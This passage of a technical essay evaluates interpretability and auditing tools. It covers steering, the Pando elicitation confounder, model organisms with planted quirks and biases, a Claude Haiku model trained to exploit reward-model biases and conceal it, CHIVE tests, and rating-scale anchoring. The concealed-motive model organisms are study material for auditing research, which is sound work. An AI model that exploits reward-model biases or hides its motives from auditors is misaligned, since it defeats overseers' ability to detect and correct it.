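The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable autoencoder was therefore better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two qualities were unrelated. Interpretability somewhat predicts usefulness for steering, but someone who always chose the more interpretable of two autoencoders would pick the worse one for steering about a third of the time.

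Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions when amplified. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The rank correlation between interpretability and the gain from selection was −0.07, which could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is even wider for the best steering features.

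That conclusion is doubtful because they measured the gain as a percentage of each autoencoder's original score. Suppose selection raises one autoencoder from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.30. The first gains 100% and the second only 50%, but the second still steers better. To test whether interpretability matters after selection, we would need to compare interpretability with the final scores.

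### What the model would have said anyway

A tool can also look useful because the investigator working without it never asked the model the right question. If a model would explain its hidden rule on request, a tool that reveals the rule adds nothing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a test designed to control for it.

They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes-or-no questions according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model sees ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it, using a decision tree that depends on one to four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, and another third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts. The rest were not trained to give explanations.

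An agent saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with additional information, and predicted its answers to 90 other questions. The table shows the percentage it got right:

| Additional information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
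| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients and relevance patching were the only white-box methods that reliably helped. Gradients measure how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the model towards yes or no, and relevance patching refines this idea. In the middle column, relevance patching beats the ten answers alone by 6.4 points but does 2.4 points worse than asking the model for its reasons, so whether it appears to help depends on the baseline.

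Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the answers the agent has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here I is the information about Y that the tool's output adds to what the predictor already has. If the tool only repeats what the agent already knows, I is zero and there can be no uplift. The lower limit of zero applies to an ideal predictor, which can ignore useless information, but Haiku 4.5's results with honesty steering show that a real agent can do worse with a tool than without one.

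The other white-box methods seem to have failed because they mostly reflected which fact the model was reading rather than whether that fact affected its decision. Good evidence about the decision didn't always improve predictions much either. For rules that used four facts, relevance patching raised the agent's score for identifying the right facts from 34 to 57 out of 100, but its prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. To make predictions, the agent also had to work out the thresholds and how the facts combined.

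### How the training of target models affects results

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour. *AuditBench* showed that tools can help with one kind of model organism and hurt with another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to have harmless quirks, with up to seven training methods for each quirk, and found that the results of interpretability tools depended strongly on the training method.

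One possible reason is that training can damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that they had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. One model, trained only to answer yes or no, gave no reason when asked for one. Such damage can affect the results of a test that compares tools with simply asking the model.

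They then trained new models on the same 80 rules with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of what the original training had damaged. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule where general abilities recovered most. Its poor results in *Pando* may therefore be due as much to those target models as to the tool.

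Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained models with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped uncover the racial bias, but steering made it harder to find a bias about age. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about racial bias in models that kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them. They also don't justify correcting results on the assumption that a more realistic model is always harder to audit. A developer's safest course is to test a tool on target models with several kinds of training and report the results for each kind separately.

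### Natural-language autoencoders and a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural-language autoencoders on one model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score an AI system's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it did. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only if it found the common cause of these behaviors: the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

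According to Anthropic, investigators without access to the training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs with the tool and in less than 3% without it. The success rate was at least four times as high with the tool, an absolute gain of more than 9 percentage points, but investigators using it still failed in at least 85% of runs. Compared with the white-box result in *AuditBench*, the relative gain is far larger, the absolute gain is only slightly larger, and the success rate is much lower. The tasks are too different for these figures to show which tool is better.

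How much the autoencoder helped also depended on which training data the investigator could search. Investigators limited to the early training data, which contained the fictional study, found the relevant documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder provided no benefit. Those with all the training data tended to search the later stages instead, and the autoencoder helped them by connecting behaviours such as adding chocolate to the idea of reward-model bias. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found in either case.

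Anthropic calls the game "a toy model of misalignment" and interprets the results cautiously, although it already uses the tool in pre-release audits. One reason for caution is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier research on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained it at a later layer, the explanations often mentioned particular biases but not their common cause. An investigator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

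### Behaviours that nobody planted

The study by Karvonen and colleagues that included the misread code function tested whether tools help explain behaviours that researchers did not plant. In its procedure, CHIVE, a target model answers each prompt 30 times, and an agent looks for surprising behaviour in the answers. Most of the prompts come from real users. The agent then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each edit can be turned into a claim that it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was 15 or less.

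A predictor agent then judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the agent's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC is the chance that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

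| Predictor agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's performance, and two clearly worsened it. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

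The agents did take the tools seriously. In one case, a user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming one, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from an unrelated default setting in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for being famous and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right answer. In another case, the explanations showed that Gemma's mistake about a piece of code was a memorised association that didn't depend on the surrounding text.

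The natural-language autoencoder made Opus 4.8 more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The tool's explanations often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

The agents could read activations but couldn't change them or edit the prompt. Otherwise they could have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. A fair test needs this restriction, but it means that CHIVE doesn't measure the value of steering and other interventions. Karvonen and colleagues list further possible explanations for the result. Activations may not contain the causal relationship, current tools may miss the form it takes there, or agents may need more help to use the tools. They regard the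 result mainly as negative evidence for harder questions that no prompt edit can settle.

Natural-language autoencoders therefore helped in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit but not here. Karvonen and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because narrow training leaves traces that stand out as unrelated to the conversation. If someone asks for an omelette recipe and the autoencoder's explanation mentions reward-model bias, the investigator has an obvious clue. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the agent can already read.

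The two tests also differ in that the investigator in the audit had to think of an explanation, while the agents in CHIVE judged explanations that someone else had proposed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their tool mainly for suggesting hypotheses, so CHIVE may not test what it does best. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this difference accounts for the result. They described four behaviours from the natural-language autoencoder paper to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes of each. For every behaviour, the cause that the tool had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This check is useful, but whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers and could have made them easier to guess. A better comparison would use the same kind of claims for planted and natural behaviours in the same target model.

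### Uplift, success and transfer

An uplift holds only for the agent and baseline in the test, but automated tests can detect small uplifts because thousands of runs are practical with agents, unlike with engineers. For an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 16% and 18%, as in the invented case, the team would need about 5,500 runs with each version. But the extra runs would make the result more precise only for the target models in the test, and wouldn't show whether it holds for models with different training.

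Whether an absolute success rate is good enough depends partly on how the team uses the tool. An investigator that succeeds in 13% of runs seems nearly useless. If the runs are independent, though, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

$$1 - 0.87^{20} \approx 94\%$$

With a 3% success rate, the chance that at least one of 20 reports is correct would be 46%. Repetition helps only a team that can check the answers, because most of the 20 reports would be wrong. The investigator must also have some chance of success with the model being tested. An average success rate of 58% could mean that it finds every behaviour a little more than half the time, or that it always finds some and never finds others.

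A tool that produces a large uplift or a high success rate on planted behaviours may not work on behaviours that nobody planted. CHIVE is the only one of these studies that tests tools on unplanted behaviours, and its results cover a few open models and tools that only read activations. A team looking for the causes of ordinary faults should still give CHIVE more weight than *AuditBench*, because its task is closer to theirs. If the team is worried that someone has deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into a model, *AuditBench* is the more relevant test.

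## How to anchor a scale of usefulness

A team can compare a success rate of 58% directly with its usefulness threshold, because both are percentages of correct answers on the same task. The team needs an anchor, which can be an item, a label or an outcome, before it can judge usefulness from a win rate of 80% or an average rating of 4.3. Task scores need anchors too, because an agent with no useful information often scores well above zero.

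### Hidden references in listening tests

Audio engineers have been anchoring their ratings since 2001. *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, is the current standard for MUSHRA, a listening test suited to systems that noticeably degrade sound, such as low-bandwidth streaming. Listeners can switch freely between an original recording and up to 12 unlabelled versions of it. These include the outputs of the systems under test, a hidden copy of the original, and two copies without the high frequencies, one cut off at 3.5 kHz and one at 7 kHz. Listeners rate every version from 0 to 100 on a line with five equal parts, from "bad" to "excellent".

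The hidden original fixes the top of the scale, because a careful listener should rate it close to 100. The filtered copies show how the systems compare with familiar levels of quality. To screen out unreliable judges, the ITU excludes listeners who rate the hidden original below 90, or the 7 kHz copy above 90, for more than 15% of the recordings.

Ratings in the middle of the scale can still shift a long way. Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, had 120 inexperienced listeners rate eleven versions of a jazz-rock recording. Half heard a set of mostly good versions, and half heard a set of mostly poor ones. Both sets contained the original and the two standard anchors. After Zieliński removed 21 unreliable listeners, the groups roughly agreed about the best and worst versions, but their ratings of the 7 kHz copy differed by as much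 as 27.3 points. That copy was third from the bottom in one set and fourth from the top in the other, and range–frequency theory would predict a difference of about 25 points.

Zieliński had suspected that a row of sliders encourages people to spread their ratings out, but showing one slider at a time didn't help. Zieliński, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) had already found discrepancies of up to 22% in MUSHRA tests, which they attributed partly to listeners stretching their ratings to fill the scale. In a later review, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, Zieliński (2016) calls such methods "inherently relative" and advises against interpreting a score by the label next to it. A system that scores 65 falls in the "good" range, but it might have been rated "fair" if it had been tested alongside better systems.

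Rescaling the results so that the best and worst anchors match would not correct this, because their scores hardly changed. The ITU also warns against using additional anchors to rescale results between tests. Keeping the whole set of items similar from one test to the next is safer.

The team with two versions of an explanation tool could borrow most of this design. The person who planted a fault could write the explanation used as the hidden reference, though there may be no one who can write it for a behaviour that nobody planted. Stored explanations from an older tool could serve as the middle anchor. The ITU prefers anchors whose flaws resemble those of the systems under test, so a fluent explanation that names the wrong cause would be a better low anchor than scrambled text.

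### Labels that depend on experience

A scale's labels can also serve as anchors. The labelled affective magnitude scale, which *Methods for Evaluating Emotions Evoked by Food Experiences* credits to Schutz and Cardello, corrects the unequal steps of the nine-point liking scale. Its designers used magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers to phrases in proportion to how much liking or disliking each expresses. These numbers determine where the phrases go on a line from "greatest imaginable dislike" to "greatest imaginable like".

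The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk and colleagues developed a similar scale for sensations, the general labelled magnitude scale. *Sweet Taste Adaptation to Sugars, Sucralose, and Their Blends* lists the positions of the scale's labels as 5.8 out of 100 for "weak", 16 for "moderate", 35 for "strong" and 53 for "very strong".

Even correctly spaced labels can mean different things to different people. Bartoshuk studied supertasters, people who experience tastes unusually intensely. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, both supertasters and other people rated a cola as slightly more than medium sweet on an ordinary scale. When they instead adjusted a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet, supertasters chose 90 decibels and the others chose 80. Since a 10-decibel increase doubles the loudness, the cola was about twice as sweet to the supertasters.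 Each group seems to have used "medium" for the middle of its own experience. *Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* concludes that comparing groups is invalid whenever they attach systematically different intensities to the labels.

For this reason the top of the general scale reads "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind", so people rate tastes against experiences unrelated to taste. In *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, 100 people rated tastes and tones on this scale and also matched them to each other, and the two methods gave similar results. Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues (2014) add in *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale* that the version for measuring liking allows valid comparisons of how much groups like food only if their most extreme likes and dislikes are unrelated to food.

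Engineers also differ in experience, so someone who has only worked with lists of features may call an explanation "very useful" when a colleague with better tools would call it poor. The team could label the top of its scale "the most useful help I have had with any technical problem", or ask engineers how many minutes of their own investigation the explanation is worth. Minutes are a convenient standard, but they may break Snyder and colleagues' condition, because a specialist gets more done in the same time than a newcomer. Both methods measure only how useful people think the explanation is.

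### One scale for ratings and comparisons

In 2020 María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published a method that uses both ratings and comparisons to estimate one set of latent qualities, mainly for judging images. In outline, its likelihood is

$$L = \prod_{i<j} \binom{n_{ij}}{w_{ij}}\, p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{\,n_{ij}-w_{ij}} \;\times\; \prod_{i,k} \frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m_{ik}-(a q_i+b)}{s}\right), \qquad p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

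The first product covers the comparisons, where item $i$ wins $w_{ij}$ of its $n_{ij}$ comparisons with item $j$. Thurstone's Case V gives the chance of each win from the latent qualities $q_i$ and $q_j$. The second product covers the ratings, where judge $k$ gives item $i$ the rating $m_{ik}$, which varies around $aq_i + b$ with standard deviation $s$, and $φ$ is the normal density. Here $a$ converts latent quality into rating points, and $b$ is the average rating of an item with zero quality. A program finds the values of $q$, $a$, $b$ and $s$ that make the observed choices and ratings most likely, measuring quality in units of $σ$ and setting one item's quality to zero.

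Suppose the new version of a tool beats the old one 76% of the time, a gap of 1σ, and their average ratings on a 7-point scale are 3.6 and 3.0. Then a is 0.6 rating points per σ. If task tests have shown that explanations need a rating of 5, the new version is short by

$$\frac{5 - 3.6}{0.6} \approx 2.3\sigma$$

An explanation that was barely good enough would beat the new version about 95% of the time. The team could test that prediction if it had such an explanation.

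The ratings also make it possible to compare items that nobody has compared directly. If two laboratories each compare only their own tools, their win rates cannot show which laboratory's tools are better, but ratings from both can. This works only if both laboratories' judges use the scale in the same way. If one laboratory's judges saw mostly poor explanations, their ratings would be too high, and the difference would appear in the model as a difference in quality. The model also assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal.

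Zhao and colleagues used a related method for their paintings, in which a few anchor paintings fixed the conversion to scores:

$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(a q_i + b)}}$$

This keeps every score between 1 and 5. They describe the scale as one their experts agreed on, not a universal one. They later had an AI model judge thousands of other paintings, comparing each with only 10 from a fixed pool of 50. A tool developer could similarly keep a pool of old explanations and compare every new version with some of them, so an improvement shared by all of this year's tools would show up in the win rates.

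### Finding the threshold in a comparison test

A fixed pool shows whether tools are improving, but the team also needs to know when they are good enough. One solution is to include an item that is known to be just good enough, such as an explanation with which engineers have found the planted fault in 90 cases out of 100. If its latent quality is t, then

$$P(\text{A beats the good-enough item}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - t}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

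A tool above the threshold wins more than half of these comparisons. If the new version in the invented case wins 12% of them, it is 1.66σ below the threshold. The old version is another 1.19σ lower, so it should win only about 2%. The team could check the model by comparing the old version with the good-enough item too. They would need a good-enough explanation for every fault in the test, because judges can only compare explanations of the same fault.

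Another solution is to let judges say that both explanations are inadequate. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing answers from two anonymous AI models, could choose "both are bad", but early versions of its ranking code counted this as a tie, which discarded the information about absolute quality. It is better to ask for a preference first and then whether either explanation is good enough to use, because this keeps the preference data.

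If judges call an explanation inadequate when their impression of it falls below t, and their two impressions are independent, then

$$P(\text{both inadequate}) = \Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu_A}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here are two possible results for a new version that wins 80% of its comparisons with the old one:

| Pairs in which both are inadequate | Position of the threshold | New version adequate | Old version adequate |
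|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60σ above the new version | 27% | 4% |
| 5% | 1.25σ below the new version | 89% | 52% |

The win rate is the same, but judges would usually refuse to use the tool in the first row. The calculation depends on the impressions being independent, which is doubtful when two versions produce similar text. Asking about each explanation separately avoids this assumption.

Judges set this threshold themselves and may set it too low. The crowd workers in Kim and colleagues' study believed more than half of the wrong predictions, so they might well have called many of the explanations adequate. A good-enough item that has passed a task test avoids this problem.

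### Differences that matter to patients

Medical researchers often have to interpret questionnaire scores that mean little by themselves. In 1989 Roman Jaeschke, Joel Singer and Gordon Guyatt proposed interpreting them by the minimal clinically important difference. This is the smallest change in a score that patients notice as a benefit and that would justify changing their treatment, if side effects and cost were not a problem. Patients with heart and lung disease filled in a questionnaire at several visits and also said how much better or worse they felt. Among those who reported a small change, scores had changed by an average of about 0.5 points per question on a 7-point scale.

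Critics point out that people remember their earlier health poorly, so their reports of change partly reflect how they feel now. Different questions and calculations can also give quite different minimums for the same questionnaire. And an average can hide large benefits. If one patient in five improves by 20 points and the rest don't change, the average gain is only 4 points, which may fall below the minimum.

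A patient can also improve by an important amount and still be in bad health. In 2005 Florence Tubach and colleagues studied people with knee osteoarthritis, who rated their pain from 0 to 100. The smallest important improvement was about 20 points, but patients generally considered their condition acceptable only when their pain was about 32 or lower. A patient whose pain falls from 80 to 58 has an important improvement but still has far more pain than most patients find acceptable.

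The same two questions apply to an interpretability tool. Suppose every model has one fault, a missed fault takes 40 hours to repair, and using the tool takes an hour. The new version's uplift of 3 percentage points saves an average of 1.2 hours of repairs per model, so it is barely worth using. It still misses 82 faults in 100, so it is far from good enough to approve a release. Measuring time is a better anchor than asking engineers whether they noticed a benefit, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion of the tool.

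### What an uninformative explanation would score

For a task test, the floor is the score that users reach with no useful information. Chance is often a poor estimate of it, as the people who chose the better price model 60% of the time with random numbers showed. Several controls give better estimates, and each answers a different question:

| Control | What a higher score with the tool shows | What remains unknown |
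|---|---|---|
| No tool | The tool adds something | Whether any extra text would have done the same |
| Blank or shuffled explanations | The content of the explanations matters | Whether a cheaper source has the same content |
| Tool applied to a randomly initialised network | The result depends on what the model learned | Whether anyone can use it |
| Asking the target model directly | The tool adds to what the model would reveal | Whether the result is good enough |

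A shuffled explanation belongs to a different neuron or case, so it has the usual length and style but the wrong content. It can also mislead an agent into doing worse than it would with no explanation, which would make the real tool look better than it is. The team should therefore run both controls, one with a shuffled explanation and one with none. Asking the model directly is often the strongest competitor, as it was in *Pando* and for several black-box tools in *AuditBench*.

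Controls are just as important for automatic scores of explanations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test called fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public website about the features of language models. The test gives a judge model an explanation and a text with some tokens marked, and the model outputs whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The accuracy calculation gives equal weight to texts where the feature was active and texts where it was not, so guessing scores 0.5.

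The number of marks in each text was a clue to whether the feature was active, because the software that prepared the texts put an average of 1.9 marks in those where it was active and 3.6 in those where it wasn't. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the inactive texts, scored 0.969, while the language models that read the explanations scored 0.838. Another rule, which wasn't given that number in advance, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

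This doesn't prove that the language models were using the clue. When Chen gave both kinds of text similar marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scored almost the same as before. Chen says published rankings of explanations have not been shown to be wrong. The danger is greater for judges trained on such data. On texts with a similar clue about position, a small model that Chen trained to predict activations without any explanations scored 83% as high as the same model trained with them.

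A shuffled control can show that a judge uses the explanations. On new texts without the clue about position, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanation and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can reach on the same items without reading the explanation.

The floor also depends on which texts are in the test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active when a text mentions either Socrates or Los Angeles, which is about 0.01% of tokens. On a random sample of tokens, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 99.99% of the time, regardless of the explanation.

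### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many methods produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

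The remedy it proposes is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights. If T is the score for the trained network, and B random networks have scores $T_1$ to $T_B$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05 if the trained network outscores them all.

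In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. BERT's activations therefore seem to reveal what it has learned about sentiment if the floor is chance, but there is no good evidence of that if the floor is random networks.

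Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did a similar check on sparse autoencoders, using the Pythia language models. Explanations of features from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers kept the trained network but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests the high scores depended on information about the words in the text, which a random network can also pass on. Many of the random networks' features responded to just one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens.

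A random network is a fair control for claims about what a model has learned, but it can still contain useful information. For example, a probe on a random network might help an engineer who only needs to know whether a review is positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework isn't meant for studies of what people understand, but warns that tests of usefulness need controls too.

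Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. In one version, the feature directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. These controls are much stronger than a blank explanation, so a near tie doesn't mean that trained autoencoders are useless. But a new autoencoder that beats an older one by 0.02 on either of the first two tests has gained less than the 0.03 that separates trained autoencoders from partly random ones.

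### How much of the gap a tool closes

Once a team knows the floor F and the ceiling C of its test, it can express a score S as the share of the gap that the tool closes:

$$N = \frac{S - F}{C - F}$$

Suppose agents predict a model's behaviour correctly in 48% of cases without the tool and 90% with the best available information, such as a full description of the planted fault. They score 0.50 with the old version of the tool and 0.56 with the new one:

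$$\frac{0.50 - 0.48}{0.90 - 0.48} \approx 5\%, \qquad \frac{0.56 - 0.48}{0.90 - 0.48} \approx 19\%$$

The new version's uplift is four times as large, but 81% of the gap remains. If the job requires a score of 0.85, a tool has to close 88% of the gap.

These figures are accurate only if the ceiling is. Suppose the agents get the full description in a form they can't use well, and score only 0.60 with it. A team that took 0.60 as the ceiling would be setting it too low, and would conclude that the new version closes most of the gap. A team could also set the ceiling too high by assuming that a perfect score is possible when the model's behaviour is partly random.

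| Ceiling | Old version (0.50) | New version (0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 4% | 15% |

If a tool closes more than 100% of the gap, the ceiling was clearly too low. For behaviours that nobody planted, the team can run each experiment twice and see how well the first set of results predicts the second. This gives a ceiling that allows for randomness, though perhaps no tool can reach it.

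The formula becomes meaningless when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by "loss recovered", in which the floor is the language model's performance with a layer's activations set to zero and the ceiling is its performance with the original activations. Heap and colleagues point out that this measure makes sense only for a trained model. A random network predicts text very badly in both cases, so an autoencoder can get a perfect score while recovering almost no performance.

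Small samples also make these estimates imprecise. If each score comes from 400 separate cases, the new version's uplift of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15 points. The new version could therefore be closing from 3% to 36% of the gap, even if the ceiling is exactly right. The old version's uplift of 2 points could easily be due to chance, so the claim of a fourfold gain is very uncertain.

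The floor will also rise as agents improve. If next year's agent scores 0.60 without the tool and 0.62 with it, and the ceiling is still 0.90, the tool closes only 7% of the gap. The score with the tool rises from 0.56 to 0.62, but the tool's contribution falls from 8 points to 2. Readers can see this only if the team publishes the floor, the ceiling and the score for each year.

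## From evaluation results to progress claims and release decisions

Once a team has its win rates, uplift, floor and ceiling, it has to decide what it can claim. "The new version is better" might mean only that judges prefer it, but a reader could take it to mean that the company can now catch dangerous models before releasing them. The team can reduce this confusion by separating four claims: that a tool is better than the last one, better than no tool, good enough for a stated job, and safe to rely on in a release decision.

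### Evidence for each kind of claim

A win rate can show that a tool is better than the last one, for the judges and criterion in the study. But the new tool may still be no better than having no tool, since it may have won only by misleading engineers less than the old one did. To show that it helps at all, the team needs an uplift test.

To claim that a tool is good enough for a job, the team needs a usefulness threshold that it set before the test, much like a food company's action standard, and results from the people who will do the job. A release decision adds the problem of misses. If a tool finds nothing and the company releases the model, nobody may notice the mistake until it has done harm. The team therefore has to know how often the tool misses a fault, which takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a tool catches at least 95% of faults, the team could try it on 59 faulty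 models and see no misses, because a tool that catches exactly 95% would manage this only about one time in twenty:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

If 2% of models have such a fault naturally, the team would have to examine nearly 3,000 models to find 59. Planting faults is quicker, but the result may not hold for natural ones.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
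| Better than the last tool | Choices, ratings or task scores for both tools on the same items | Ratings from different years and different sets of items |
| Better than no tool | Uplift over the best alternative that users already have | A win rate against another tool, or a score above chance |
| Good enough for a stated job | Performance above a threshold set in advance, with the intended users | A large uplift or a high average rating |
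| Safe to rely on in a release decision | Rates of misses and false alarms for the faults that matter, in similar models | A good average, or a list of cases in which the tool worked |

### Are neurons more interpretable than researchers assumed?

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In late 2026, several studies argued that neurons had been reasonable to study all along. Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire write that neurons are "more interpretable than previously assumed". Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

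These claims are relative to an earlier belief, not to another tool. The evidence from Tigges and colleagues supports them for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its main layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A judge that read a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. Passages on the same topic that don't activate the neuron would be a harder test. After a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. That figure has a floor and a ceiling, but it measures the description's fidelity, not whether anyone can use it to do a job.

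The most quoted figure comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all changed between the two results, so the roughly fiftyfold difference doesn't measure improvement. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. The essay includes a number partly because "early reviewers felt unanchored" without one.

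Other studies compare neurons with existing tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs" (sparse autoencoders). This is reassuring only to the extent that SAEs are useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, come closer to a claim of usefulness. They report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. A team without labelled examples could reasonably use neurons as detectors, but a team that has them would usually do better to train a classifier. Neither paper establishes that neurons are good enough to screen a model before release.

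### The case for measuring progress on tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on problems closer to AI safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new rule, which is to choose a real goal, find a "proxy task" that gives objective feedback on progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. Success on a good proxy task would change the researchers' minds about whether they were getting closer to the goal.

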